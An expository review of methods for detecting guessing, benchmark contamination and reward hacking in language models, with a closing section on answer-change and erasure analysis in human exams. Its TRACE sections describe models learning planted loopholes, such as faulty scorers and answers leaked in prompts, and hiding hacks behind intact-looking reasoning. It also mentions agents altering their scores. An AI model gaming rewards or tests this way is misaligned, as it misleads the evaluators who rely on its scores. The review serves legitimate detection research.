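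Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, went further and prevented models from writing any reasoning before the answer. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. For each model, they fitted a curve of success rate against the time people need to answer a question, and found where the success rate is 50%. For GPT-5.5, this was at about three minutes. They also measured a question's difficulty by the smallest number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve it. By that measure, GPT-5.5 had a 50% success rate on questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens.

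These figures are approximate. Ward and colleagues had no human times for some benchmarks, so they used estimates by the language model Claude Opus 4.7. Some questions tested factual recall, where a model may know the answer without any reasoning. But the restrictions may have hampered models that normally reason in writing, so their true capacity could be higher. Either way, an immediate answer to a three-minute question is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 was guessing.

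A short chain of thought also becomes weaker evidence of guessing with each generation of models. The length of task, measured in human time, that models get right 50% of the time without a chain has doubled about every 373 days (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days). On that trend, it was about 45 seconds two years before GPT-5.5. An evaluator who set a minimum chain length using the best models of that time would flag as guesses many answers that newer models can work out without writing anything.

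### Deep-thinking tokens

If models can do some of the work without writing it down, researchers may be able to measure that work inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, then converts the last layer's output into a probability for every possible next token. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tracks how each prediction develops by applying the same conversion to every earlier layer's output. This gives the probabilities that the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

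They then compare these probabilities with the final ones. If the model has $L$ layers, and $p_l$ is the set of probabilities at layer $l$, the difference is

$$D_l = H\left(\frac{p_L + p_l}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_L) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_l)$$

where $H$ is entropy, the measure of uncertainty that also underlies mutual information. The difference is zero when the two sets are identical. A token settles at the first layer where the difference is 0.5 or less. If this happens only in about the last 15% of layers, the token counts as a deep-thinking token. In GPT-OSS-120B, which has 36 layers, this means layer 31 or later. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in the response:

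$$\text{DTR} = \frac{\text{deep-thinking tokens}}{\text{all tokens}}$$

In an example response from GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "and" and "is" settled early. The final answer and numbers after an equals sign settled late, though the answer settled earlier once it had appeared in the text. Padding a chain of thought with stock phrases would therefore lengthen it but probably lower its ratio.

Chen and colleagues tested the ratio on three mathematics competitions and GPQA-Diamond, with 25 responses to each question. They used eight variants of reasoning models, counting each effort level of a model as a separate variant. For each variant and benchmark, they sorted the responses by ratio into five equal groups and correlated the groups' ratios with their accuracy. Across the 32 combinations, the average correlation with accuracy was 0.687 for the ratio and −0.594 for the token count.

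Preferring shorter responses would therefore have given a correlation of 0.594, not far below that of the ratio. The ratio did better with GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, where the usual pattern reversed and longer responses were more accurate on three of the four benchmarks. On those three, length correlated with accuracy at 0.50, 0.68 and 0.87, and the ratio also correlated positively with accuracy. But the ratio had exceptions too, such as a correlation with accuracy of −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on AIME 2024.

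Correlations between five group averages are usually much higher than correlations between individual responses. The groups also mix different questions. If easy questions tend to produce higher ratios, the groups will differ in accuracy even if right and wrong answers to the same question have similar ratios. Testing this would require sorting the 25 responses to each question by ratio, as Hassid and colleagues did by length.

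A low ratio does not identify a guess either. Chen and colleagues note that a token that settles early isn't necessarily worse. Answer letters such as "D" can settle late, so a response of just that letter could have a ratio of 100%, whether the model solved the problem or picked an option at random. Evaluators also need access to the model's layers to measure the ratio, which rules out most commercial models.

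### What a guess detector would need

To identify guesses, a statistical model like LaRT would need a mixture component, a separate category for answers that the language model did not work out. Let $\pi$ be the probability that it works on the item, $P_{\text{work}}$ its chance of success if it does, and $g$ the chance that a guess is right. The joint densities of result and token count $t$ are then

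$$f(\text{right}, t) = \pi P_{\text{work}} f_{\text{right}}(t) + (1-\pi)\, g\, f_{\text{guess}}(t)$$

$$f(\text{wrong}, t) = \pi (1-P_{\text{work}}) f_{\text{wrong}}(t) + (1-\pi)(1-g) f_{\text{guess}}(t)$$

Among worked answers, wrong ones tend to have longer chains of thought than right ones, so the two have separate length distributions. Xu and colleagues propose a related extension for future work, building on Wang and Xu's mixture model for human response times.

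Modelling the lengths of right and wrong worked answers separately can change the estimated probability that a short chain of thought was a guess. Suppose that a language model guesses on 5% of four-option questions and is right 80% of the time on the rest. Its guesses typically take 300 tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.6 on the log scale, and its worked answers typically take 3,000, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If it answers after 1,000 tokens, the probability that it guessed is 6% when the answer is right and 43% when it is wrong. But if wrong worked answers typically take 4,500 tokens, the 43% rises to 95%.

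Estimating these distributions takes repeated samples. With only one answer per question, an evaluator cannot tell whether a chain is unusually short for that question or the question always produces short chains. Twenty or more runs with fixed settings would show the usual range. The evaluator could also test whether multiple-choice answers with the shortest chains are right only at chance rates, the same check that supports response-time cut-offs for people.

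A separate cluster of short answers would not prove guessing, since routing or a quicker method could also produce one. Evaluators therefore need some answers that they can identify as guesses without relying on length. They can create these by removing a fact that the question depends on and making the model choose an option anyway. Telling a model to answer without reasoning is less reliable, because it may still work out the answer internally. Recalled answers need their own labels, which could come from a model that researchers have deliberately trained on some of the items. Reward hacking, which chain length alone has failed to reveal, also needs its own labels.

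The evaluator could then test the detector on labelled answers that were not used to build it. The test needs a fairly large set of honest answers as well as guesses. Even if the detector raised no false alarms on 300 independent honest answers, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. If only one answer in a hundred were a guess, about half the answers flagged by a detector with that rate would be honest, even if it caught every guess.

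## Tests of how early a model has its answer

The indicators described so far come from observing a language model without interfering. In a truncation test, the researcher cuts short or removes the model's chain of thought and makes it answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after a tenth of its chain as after all of it, the rest probably did not affect the answer. Researchers cannot tell this from the chain's length, because a model may keep writing long after it could have answered.

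### Early answering

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used such a test, which they called early answering, to find out how often a model's conclusion is already settled before it writes its reasoning. They collected 100 chains of thought from a 175-billion-parameter model for each question in eight multiple-choice sets. The chains averaged four sentences. The researchers had the model choose an option with none of the chain, then with its first sentence, then with its first two, and so on. They counted how often each choice matched the one the model made after the full chain.

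The researchers plotted how often the model's answer matched the one it gave after the full chain of thought, against the share of the chain kept, and measured the area over the curve. This area is 0 if the model would have given the same final answer without writing anything, and it grows as the answer depends more on the later sentences. Four of the eight sets show the range of results.

| Question set | Area over the curve | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
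|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

On ARC Easy, the model rarely needed its chain of thought and was right 96% of the time without one. It settled on answers early there because the questions were easy, not because it was taking a shortcut. On LogiQA, the chain often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one percentage point, so a later answer isn't necessarily better.

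Early answers were also more common in larger models. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion one. Lanham and colleagues also gave models of different sizes sums of 2 to 16 numbers. The answer was more likely to be the same with and without a chain when the model was larger or the sum was easier. How early a model has its answer therefore depends on how hard the question is for that model, and a test for gaming has to allow for this.

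Lanham and colleagues did not independently know how the model reached its answers, so they could not check what an early answer meant in a particular case. Later researchers avoided this problem by introducing a known cause for the model's answers themselves.

### The TRACE score

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, adapted early answering to detect reward hacking that a model does not mention in its chain of thought. One of their prompts begins with the number 0, which looks like a problem number but is the correct answer. The problem is about a horse that earns and pays carrots as it jumps around a chessboard. The model works out a net gain of 2 carrots, then concludes that the maximum is 0. A reader might see only clumsy reasoning in the response.

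The test assumes that exploiting the loophole takes less work than solving the problem. If so, a model that exploits it can earn the reward with only a small part of its chain of thought, whereas a model that solves the problem honestly needs most of its chain and would lose the reward if it had to answer early.

To calculate the TRACE score, researchers cut the chain of thought in a complete response at set percentages of its length. After each cut, they insert markers that end the reasoning and open the final answer, which forces the model to answer. For mathematics problems, Wang and colleagues sampled five answers at each cut and averaged their rewards. For programming problems, they took one program at each cut and used the share of tests it passed, or the full reward if it exploited a fault in the scoring.

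The score is the area under the curve of average reward against the share of the chain kept. With $K+1$ evenly spaced cuts, average rewards $r_0$ to $r_K$, and straight lines between the points, it is

$$\text{TRACE} = \frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{r_0}{2} + r_1 + \dots + r_{K-1} + \frac{r_K}{2}\right)$$

Suppose that two responses give these rewards:

| Share of the chain kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | TRACE score |
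|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.975 |
| Response B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.325 |

For response A, the sum in brackets is 0.4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5, or 3.9, and a quarter of that is 0.975. For response B, the sum is 0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5, or 1.3, and a quarter of that is 0.325. Both responses earn the full reward in the end, so an ordinary benchmark would score them equally. But the model that wrote response A could usually have earned the reward without writing any reasoning.

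A high TRACE score means an early answer, whereas a high area over the curve in the earlier study means a late one. TRACE also checks whether the early answer earns the reward, while Lanham and colleagues checked whether it matched the final answer. The two checks can give different results if, for example, a faulty scoring program accepts any negative number. A model might answer −3 after one cut and −22 after another, and both answers would earn the reward although they do not match.

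*Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) proposes a version that again compares early answers with the model's own final answer. It needs no answer key or scoring program and is meant to find responses that rely on a hint in the prompt. It would probably work less well for the negative-number fault, where early answers can vary and still exploit the scoring.

A TRACE score also needs a cut-off. Wang and colleagues used the same model's average score before the reinforcement learning in which it could discover the loophole. They assumed that this earlier version did not hack, and counted any response that scored above its average as hacking. An average is in general a poor cut-off, because half of all honest responses would exceed it if their scores were spread evenly around it. Wang and colleagues expected fewer false alarms because the earlier version solves mostly easy problems, which need little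 reasoning. An honest model that has since learned to solve harder problems should need more of its chain of thought and so score lower.

### Experiments with planted loopholes

Wang and colleagues planted two kinds of loophole, one in the prompt and one in the scoring.

| | Answer in the prompt | Fault in the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The correct answer appears as the problem number | Any negative number counts as correct |
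| Programming | The prompt contains a correct program and tells the model not to use it | Any program containing the word "else" passes |

The researchers trained two copies of each model on these tasks, one with the loophole and one without, using small open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families. They counted the copy trained with the loophole as a hacking model once it earned more reward than the other copy.

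The researchers then labelled each response by changing the loophole. If the prompt had contained the correct answer, they replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model now failed. If the scoring had been faulty, they rescored the same response without the fault. A response counted as hacked if it earned the reward only because of the loophole. These labels do not depend on the chain of thought or on TRACE, so they are cleaner than the labels in the licensing exam that Chen and colleagues studied, which investigators had based partly on data analysis.

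For comparison, Wang and colleagues had a separate language model read each response and judge whether it showed signs of exploitation. They used the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 for mathematics and the 32-billion-parameter version for programming, both larger than the models being checked.

In the first experiment, the hacking and honest models answered the same problems, all with the loophole present, and the researchers kept only responses that earned the full reward. TRACE had a higher F1 than the reading model for both kinds of loophole, an improvement that Wang and colleagues put at more than 65% in mathematics and more than 30% in programming. The reading model did especially badly on the negative-number fault, because some hacking models left their reasoning intact and only added a minus sign to the final answer, so there was almost nothing suspicious to read. When forced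 to answer early, these models gave negative numbers at every cut.

Separating hacked from honest responses by the same model is harder, because the detector cannot rely on differences between two models. The researchers tested this by giving a hacking model with 3 billion parameters some problems with the answer in the prompt and some without. In mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 near 1, while the reading model levelled off at about 0.7. In programming, TRACE held at about 0.6 and the reading model stayed below 0.1. An F1 of 0.6 still leaves many errors; it could mean, for example, that four in ten flags are false and that the detector misses four in ten hacks.

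Real training data are unlikely to have the same loophole in every problem. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained models on mixtures in which about a quarter of the mathematics problems had the answer in the prompt, or half had faulty scoring. The models still learned to hack where they could, and TRACE had an F1 above 0.8 in both cases, higher than the reading model's.

Chain length did not separate the hacking and honest copies, because it changed in similar ways in both during training, while the TRACE score rose sharply only in the hacking copy. A hacking model can write as much as an honest one, using the text to justify an answer it already has. The responses were short, however, with a limit of 1,024 tokens in mathematics, whereas reasoning models often write many thousands.

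Tests that cut the chain of thought short cannot be used on a model that doesn't write one. In the programming task where "else" was enough to pass, the smallest Qwen model learned to skip the reasoning altogether, so the researchers left it out of the comparison.

Wang and colleagues also suggest using TRACE to find unknown loopholes. They split responses into two groups by TRACE score alone and asked another language model what distinguished the groups. It correctly pointed to the problem numbers, which it failed to do when the groups were based on the reading model's verdicts. But the prompt had already told it that hacked cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question. The experiment therefore shows that TRACE grouped the responses usefully, but it is weak evidence that the procedure would find a truly unknown loophole.

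### Telling a remembered answer from skill

A model that has memorized the answer to a benchmark question should be able to give it early. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, test for this with the Zero-CoT Probe, which removes the whole chain of thought. With an open model, they begin its response with the words "The final answer is" and an opening bracket, so the model fills in the answer straight away.

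A capable model can solve some problems without written reasoning, as the results for GPT-5.5 suggest, so a correct immediate answer isn't enough to show that the model remembered it. Lan and colleagues therefore compare each original question with a copy that needs the same steps but has different numbers. One original asks for the average number of pages per book when Jack has six books in a stack 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch. The answer is 160. In the altered copy, Emily has five notebooks in a stack 15 inches thick, with 90 pages to the inch, and the answer is 270. As with the variant of the bat-and-ball puzzle, a model that repeats the old answer is right only on the original question.

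Suppose two models both answer 40% of the original questions correctly without reasoning, so the original questions alone can't distinguish them. On the altered copies, the first still gets 40% and the second gets 20%. Skill can explain the first model's immediate answers, but about half of the second model's correct answers seem to depend on having seen the originals.

The comparison is only fair if the copies are no harder than the originals. In this study, one language model wrote the copies, keeping each number at roughly the same size, and two others checked the solutions. Five human raters judged 100 copies from each of two benchmarks. They found 99 correct in each set, and rated 93 in one set and 94 in the other as difficult as the original.

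The researchers also made a third version with new wording but the original numbers. A developer might train on reworded questions so that methods that look for exact phrases miss the contamination. The table shows the accuracy of DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL when it answered without reasoning.

| Questions | Original | Reworded, same numbers | Altered numbers | Contamination score for the originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
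| MATH | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% | 1.000 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 29.7% | 27.3% | 21.7% | 0.993 |
| GSM1K (similar problems published later) | 16.0% | – | 18.3% | 0.500 |

The MATH and GSM8K questions came from the sets' training portions, which the model's developers confirm they used. Accuracy fell on both when the numbers were changed. On GSM1K, which the model could not have trained on, the altered questions were no harder than the originals. Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed the same pattern, falling from 49.3% to 31.3% on MATH but only from 23.3% to 22.2% on GSM1K. The GSM1K result is good evidence that changing the numbers does not in itself make such questions harder.

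On MATH, rewording alone cut DeepSeek's advantage on familiar questions from about 17 percentage points to 10. The model's memorization therefore depended partly on the exact wording, but more than half of the advantage remained after rewording.

### The contamination score

The contamination score, which Lan and colleagues call Contamination Confidence, starts from a statistical test of the gap between original and altered questions. The test gives a p-value, $p$, the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no contamination. A standard formula turns this into an upper limit on the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are with contamination than without it:

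$$B = \frac{1}{-e\,p\ln p} \ \text{ if } p < \frac{1}{e}, \qquad B = 1 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

The contamination score is then

$$C = \frac{B}{B + 1}$$

The score runs from 0.5, which means no evidence of contamination, to 1. A p-value of 0.05 gives 0.71, and a p-value of 0.01 gives 0.89.

The score of 0.89 is the highest probability of contamination that the data can support for someone who initially thought contamination was as likely as not. It does not mean that the benchmark has an 89% chance of being contaminated. For someone who initially expected only one benchmark in ten to be contaminated, the same p-value would support a probability of at most 47%.

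Lan and colleagues' own figures appear to contradict their claim that the score measures how severe the contamination is as well as how likely. They trained a model on reworded questions from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, and applied the probe to samples of different sizes.

| Questions in the sample | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on altered copies | Contamination score |
|---|---|---|---|
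| 50 | 28.0% | 18.0% | 0.578 |
| 100 | 28.0% | 18.0% | 0.794 |
| 1,000 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 1.000 |

The gap is 10 percentage points in every row, but the score goes from almost no evidence to near certainty. The score therefore measures how strong the evidence is, and the gap is a better guide to how much the model remembers.

In the same experiment, the researchers trained the model on half of Omni-MATH and held out the other half. With the full samples, the probe gave scores near 1 for the training half and between 0.55 and 0.64 for the held-out half, depending on the measure. They also tried to evade the probe by training a model on a mixture of reworded questions and questions with new numbers. Without reasoning, that model still answered 39.2% of the original questions correctly, compared with 28.6% of the altered copies made for the probe.

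A model trained on enough variants might do equally well on questions with new numbers, and the probe would then find nothing. Lan and colleagues consider this result correct, because the model would have learned to solve the problem. But the probe may also miss the milder contamination that Nwadike and colleagues describe, in which a model has practised one type of question thousands of times.

### Whether memory raised the benchmark score

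When Qwen2.5-Math could reason as usual, the signs of memorization on GSM8K disappeared. It got 95.8% of the original questions right, 94.6% of the reworded ones and 96.2% of those with altered numbers. Lan and colleagues conclude that reasoning hides contamination, and that tests for contamination must remove the chain of thought.

The same figures allow a more favourable reading, in which the model had seen the GSM8K questions and apparently remembered some answers, but this did not noticeably raise its score. When allowed to reason, as is normal in benchmarks, it did just as well on questions it could not have memorised. By contrast, when the researchers trained models on Omni-MATH and on a mixture of science and finance questions, ordinary accuracy rose on the half of the questions the models had seen and stayed stable on the other half.

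Evaluators therefore need to compare a model's accuracy on original and altered questions twice, once without reasoning to test whether it remembers answers, and once with reasoning to test whether remembering them inflates its score. When accuracy is around 96%, the second comparison can reveal little inflation, because the model has almost no room to do better on the originals.

### Early answers inside the model

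A model can also settle on an answer early in the calculations for a single token. He, Zhao and colleagues, in *LogitTrace*, look for this just before the model writes the first token of its answer. As with deep-thinking tokens, they convert each layer's output into probabilities for the next token, but keep only those for the digits 0 to 9. A small neural network learns from labelled examples how these probabilities develop across the layers. On contaminated questions, the model tends to favour an answer in earlier layers.

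With Qwen-2.5-7B, LogitTrace flagged 95.6% of contaminated questions and 5.6% of clean ones. After the questions were reworded, it flagged 63.1% of the contaminated ones and 2.2% of the clean ones. A simpler method, which checks whether the model can complete a question word for word, flagged only 16.7% of the reworded contaminated questions. Translating the questions into French reduced LogitTrace's detection rate further, to 20.0%.

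The contaminated and clean questions came from different benchmarks, so the network may partly have learned to tell the benchmarks apart. To address this, He and colleagues applied the detector to the same questions before and after training a model on them. The share it flagged rose from 2.2% to as much as 45.1%, so exposure itself changes the signal. But the detector still missed more than half of the questions, even though the model could by then reproduce 78.5% of the texts exactly.

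LogitTrace has no equivalent of the altered-number comparison to separate memory from skill. When He and colleagues applied it to the mathematics questions in MMLU, it flagged 94.9% of them, and the model's accuracy was 33 percentage points higher on the flagged questions than on the rest. They take this as a sign that the model was familiar with the flagged questions, but the same difference would appear if LogitTrace were picking out easy questions.

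### Innocent reasons for an early answer

Easy questions are also a problem for TRACE. If an honest model answers a question correctly 90% of the time without reasoning, and always after a quarter of its chain, its TRACE score is 0.99, higher than that of response A. Wang and colleagues address this by comparing the model with its earlier version, but legitimate training can also make questions easier. In their experiments, the honest copies' scores stayed flat or fell during training. They tested small models on difficult problems, so the result may not hold for a stronger model that learns to solve many of the questions without writing out any reasoning.

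Altered questions would not always help here. They can expose a remembered answer, because the old answer is now wrong, but a scoring program that accepts any negative number will accept one for the altered question too.

Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions raise the TRACE score. Suppose response B came from a question with four options, and the model guesses whenever it does not yet know the answer. The reward with no chain is then 0.25 instead of 0, and the score rises from 0.325 to 0.49. The cut-off would rise too if the earlier version of the model answered the same kind of question, because its average would include similar luck. Wang and colleagues also found that models trained on multiple-choice questions come to rely less on their chains. They suspect that these models learn to pick likely answers from the options. If so, a high score might reveal a real shortcut that comes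 from the question format rather than from a leak or a scoring fault.

A model that keeps writing after it has found the answer also gets a higher score, because TRACE measures the share of the chain rather than the number of tokens. If the model behind response B kept checking its work until the chain was twice as long, the original curve would fill the first half and the reward would be 1 throughout the second. The score would rise from 0.325 to 0.66, although the model found the answer in the same way. Wang and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, measuring this effect by comparing the trained model with its earlier version on questions known to have no loophole, then raising the cut-off to allow for it.

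### When the comparison model or the chain is unsuitable

The cut-off depends on an earlier model that does not hack. If honest responses average 0.30, but a fifth of the earlier model's responses exploit a loophole and average 0.95, the cut-off rises to 0.43. Some hacks by the trained model would then go unnoticed. Wang and colleagues propose setting the cut-off on a small set of questions that evaluators believe to be clean, or using a high percentile of the earlier scores instead of the average. A percentile would also give evaluators more control over false alarms, but they did not test either remedy.

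Outsiders usually have no access to an earlier version of a commercial model. They also can't truncate a chain of thought that the company hides, which rules out TRACE, or examine the model's layers, which rules out LogitTrace. The Zero-CoT Probe needs only the final answer, so Lan and colleagues could apply it to OpenAI's models by telling them to give only the answer. GPT-4o complied on at least 92.8% of the questions and GPT-5.1 on at least 98.6%, and no hidden reasoning tokens were reported for either model in these responses. The researchers warn that such instructions may stop working as companies train models to reason step by step.

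Lan and colleagues' results are less clear for commercial models than for models with known training data. GPT-4o answered 38.0% of the original MATH-500 questions correctly and 32.9% of the altered ones, and its contamination score was 0.984. On the GSM8K test questions, the gap was under three percentage points and the contamination score was 0.855. GPT-5.1's contamination score was about 0.55 on both sets, and they make no claim about what it trained on.

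Outsiders may also lack access to the most sensitive measure, the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. On MATH-500, this probability gave Qwen2.5-Math a contamination score above 0.998, while its accuracy gave a score of 0.52, which is practically no evidence of contamination. A commercial model that shows only its answers could pass the accuracy test even if it had memorised as much as Qwen2.5-Math.

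### Whether planted loopholes resemble real ones

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their loopholes are simplified, and real ones are unlikely to be as simple as a minus sign or the word "else". In one experiment, they replaced the leaked answer with a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, to make it harder to use. The models took longer to learn the trick but eventually earned almost the full reward. They also had to write out more of the calculation, and a language model reading the chain of thought caught these hacks more often.

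This suggests that the two methods can complement each other. A hack that takes little work should produce a high TRACE score, while one that takes more work is more likely to leave evidence in the model's written reasoning. But the researchers did not report TRACE scores for the harder hints, so it is unclear how quickly the score falls as a loophole takes more work to exploit.

The first premise of the test fails if exploiting the loophole takes as much work as doing the task. An agent may have to explore a system for a long time to find a way to change its score, and many of the agents in the *BenchShield* runs did legitimate work before they tried to change their scores. For complicated loopholes, Wang and colleagues suggest telling the model to finish its reasoning quickly, instead of forcing an immediate answer, and measuring how much more it needs to write. This method is also untested.

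Penalising high TRACE scores during training may teach models to hack without giving the answer early, which would make the score a weaker detector.

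## Answer changes by people and by models

A truncation test interrupts a chain of thought to find out when the model has its answer. People and models also change their answers without being interrupted, and testers can often recover the earlier answer from an eraser mark, a log or the text. Researchers have studied answer changes in people since the 1920s, at first to find out whether changing answers improves scores. Testing companies later used such changes to catch teachers who corrected wrong answers on their pupils' answer sheets.

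### How often people change answers

*Investigation of answer changes on the USMLE® Step 2 Clinical Knowledge examination* covers 27,830 candidates for a US medical licence. They could return to earlier items within each one-hour block of the exam, but not after the block ended. The table gives averages per candidate for one block of about 44 items.

| What the candidate did | Items |
|---|---|
| Returned to the item | 16.0 |
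| Returned and kept the answer | 14.6 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 0.59 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 0.40 |
| Changed from one wrong answer to another | 0.38 |
| Changed from right to wrong and back again | 0.03 |

Candidates kept their answer on 91% of the items they revisited. Overall, 68% of candidates changed at least one answer. Of these, 44.7% raised their score by doing so, 27.8% lowered it, and the rest saw no change. The average gain was 0.19 items, less than half a percentage point.

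Revisits are poor evidence of carelessness or guessing. Candidates who failed the exam revisited 12.1 items per block and the strongest group revisited 17.9, possibly because weaker candidates needed more of the hour to finish. The time spent on a revisit is also a poor guide to whether changing the answer helped. After adjustment for ability and difficulty, changes from wrong to right took 44.0 seconds and changes from right to wrong took 46.4. Ability made a somewhat larger difference, with the strongest group making 1.58 wrong-to-right changes for every right-to-wrong one, compared with 1.28 among those who failed.

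Other studies also find that changing answers helps on average. In *Answer changing in multiple choice assessment change that answer when in doubt*, 72 of 79 medical students changed at least one answer. On average, 48.2% of a student's changes went from wrong to right, 21.6% from right to wrong and 30.2% from wrong to wrong. Changing the same answer again rarely helped, since 77.9% of those further changes went from one wrong answer to another. *Going With First Instinct Not Always Best Test Strategy, Research Finds* (Adams, 2013) reports an average gain from changing answers on the GRE. According to New York University's Stern School of Business, a review of 33 studies found none in which test-takers lost marks overall by changing answers.

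One later study reported losses at every ability level, but its authors withdrew the result because of an error in their analysis. Another researcher reanalysed the data and found that 76% of the test-takers had improved their scores. Many people still believe they should stick with their first answer. *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy* (2005) attributes this partly to regret, because people blame themselves more for abandoning a right answer than for keeping a wrong one.

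### Changing an answer and reviewing it

People who change an answer usually have a reason, such as a misread word or a fact they have just remembered, so these figures do not mean that people should change more answers. Kim (2019), in *Partial Identification of Answer Reviewing Effects in Multiple-Choice Exams*, cites his earlier finding that changing helps the people who do it but would harm those who keep their answers. Suppose that 60% of the answers people keep on four-option items are right. If people switched each of these answers to another option at random, they would lose all the right ones and correct only a third of the other 40%, so accuracy would fall to 13%.

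Even an answer that is probably wrong can be worth keeping. PsyPost's *Should you rely on first instincts when answering a multiple choice exam* describes an experiment in which students marked each answer as known or guessed. On the questions they were least sure about, the first answers they kept were wrong more than half the time. But an answer with a 45% chance of being right is better than a random pick from the other three options, which would have an 18% chance. Changing helps only if the student has some idea of which other option is right.

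Kim also distinguishes changing an answer from reviewing it. Paper answer sheets don't show whether someone reviewed an answer and kept it, so researchers can't use them to tell how much a typical review helps. They can still tell whether reviewing helped or harmed the people who did it, because reviewing affects a score only when someone changes a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one. Using this method, Kim found that reviewing generally helped in a statewide mathematics test.

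Computer logs record how many times candidates revisit items. In the licensing exam, 16 revisits brought a net gain of 0.19 items, or about 1.2 percentage points per revisit. A log cannot show whether the candidate reread the item or just passed through it on the way to another.

### Erasure analysis

Because honest changes are few and bring only a small gain, a class with many wrong-to-right changes stands out. Erasure analysis uses an optical scanner to find the faint marks that remain after a pupil, or someone else, rubs out an answer. Analysts then compare the class's average number of wrong-to-right changes, $\bar{x}$, with the norm for the same test:

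$$z = \frac{\bar{x} - \mu}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average number of such changes per pupil, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between pupils, and $n$ is the number of pupils in the class. Suppose that 25 pupils average 3 wrong-to-right changes, where $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 1.5$. The standard error is $1.5/\sqrt{25} = 0.3$, so the class average is $(3 - 1)/0.3 \approx 6.7$ standard errors above the norm. If the pupils are independent and class averages follow a bell curve, the chance of an average this high is less than one in ten billion.

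Pupils in one class are not independent, however. Their teacher may have told all of them to check their work, or given them more time to do so. If the numbers of changes by any two classmates have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.1, the result falls from 6.7 standard errors to 3.6, and with 0.2 it falls to 2.8. If class results follow a bell curve, about one class in 400 would be at least 2.8 standard errors above average, so a state with thousands of classes should have several without any cheating. Analysts can avoid part of this problem by measuring how much the averages of trusted classes differ, since those differences already include the effect of shared teaching.

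The bell curve also only approximates the distribution of small counts. *Three New Methods for Analysis of Answer Changes* reports that the erasure detection index, a widely discussed statistic, often raises too many false alarms unless analysts correct for the approximation, and that the corrected index detects less tampering.

Comparing wrong-to-right changes with all changes helps to rule out innocent explanations such as a reminder to check one's work. A reminder should produce more changes of every kind, while a person with an answer key will mostly change wrong answers to right ones. The *Comprehensive Audit Report* (2009) from Georgia's Governor's Office of Student Achievement (GOSA) compared these changes for a mathematics retest. Pupils in the comparison group averaged 2.05 changes, 0.75 of them from wrong to right. In five suspect schools, the averages ranged from 4.31 to 21.72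 changes, with 1.77 to 15.19 from wrong to right. GOSA also reported correlations of 0.93 to 0.97 in these schools, which it took to mean that the changes were consistently correct.

Scanners also misread some answer changes. If a pupil marks the right answer, changes it to a wrong one and then changes it back, a scanner may treat the wrong answer as the first one and record a wrong-to-right change. Kim cites a 1929 study in which such multiple corrections made up 2.5% of all changes, so they could hardly account for 15 changes per pupil.

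### The Atlanta investigation

Georgia applied erasure analysis to every elementary and middle school in the state after its 2009 tests. According to the Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *The Atlanta Public Schools Cheating Scandal*, the testing company concluded that a class more than three standard deviations above the state average must have had outside help. That conclusion is too strong, since a bell curve puts one class in 740 above this limit by chance, and shared influences would put more classes above it.

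The clustering of flags in Atlanta is better evidence. In 52 of Atlanta's 90 schools (58%), more than a fifth of the classes were over the limit, compared with 54 of the roughly 1,800 schools (3%) in the rest of the state. According to WABE's *Governor’s Report Reveals CRCT Analysis*, a school district spokesman accepted the findings but cautioned that the number of erasures is not in itself evidence of irregularities.

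The evidence of who had changed the answers came from interviews. The Governor's Special Investigators describe more than 2,100 interviews and 800,000 documents in *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools*. They found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined and named 178 educators, 82 of whom confessed. The Office of Governor Nathan Deal published an outline of the findings in July 2011, in *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe*.

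If the investigators were right, cheating took place in at least 79% of the 56 schools they examined. They had already seen the erasure counts, which may have influenced their judgement in doubtful cases. But educators confessed in 30 of the schools, and that evidence does not depend on assuming that pupils' erasures were independent of one another.

A high erasure count for a class does not show who was responsible. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the district rehired four principals of schools with extremely high erasure rates because its investigation had found no evidence for the charges against them.

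Erasure analysis mainly catches tampering by staff, who can get hold of a whole class's answer sheets after the test. If one pupil in a class of 25 copies two answers from a neighbour, the class average rises by only 0.08.

### A model of each pupil's changes

Van der Linden and Jeon (2012), in *Modeling Answer Changes on Test Items*, developed a test that can be applied to single pupils. Their model estimates ability from a pupil's initial answers. It then gives the probability $p_j$ that a pupil of this ability who first got item $j$ wrong would correct it on review. The expected number of wrong-to-right changes is the sum of these probabilities over the items the pupil first got wrong. If changes on different items are independent, the variance is

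$$\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$$

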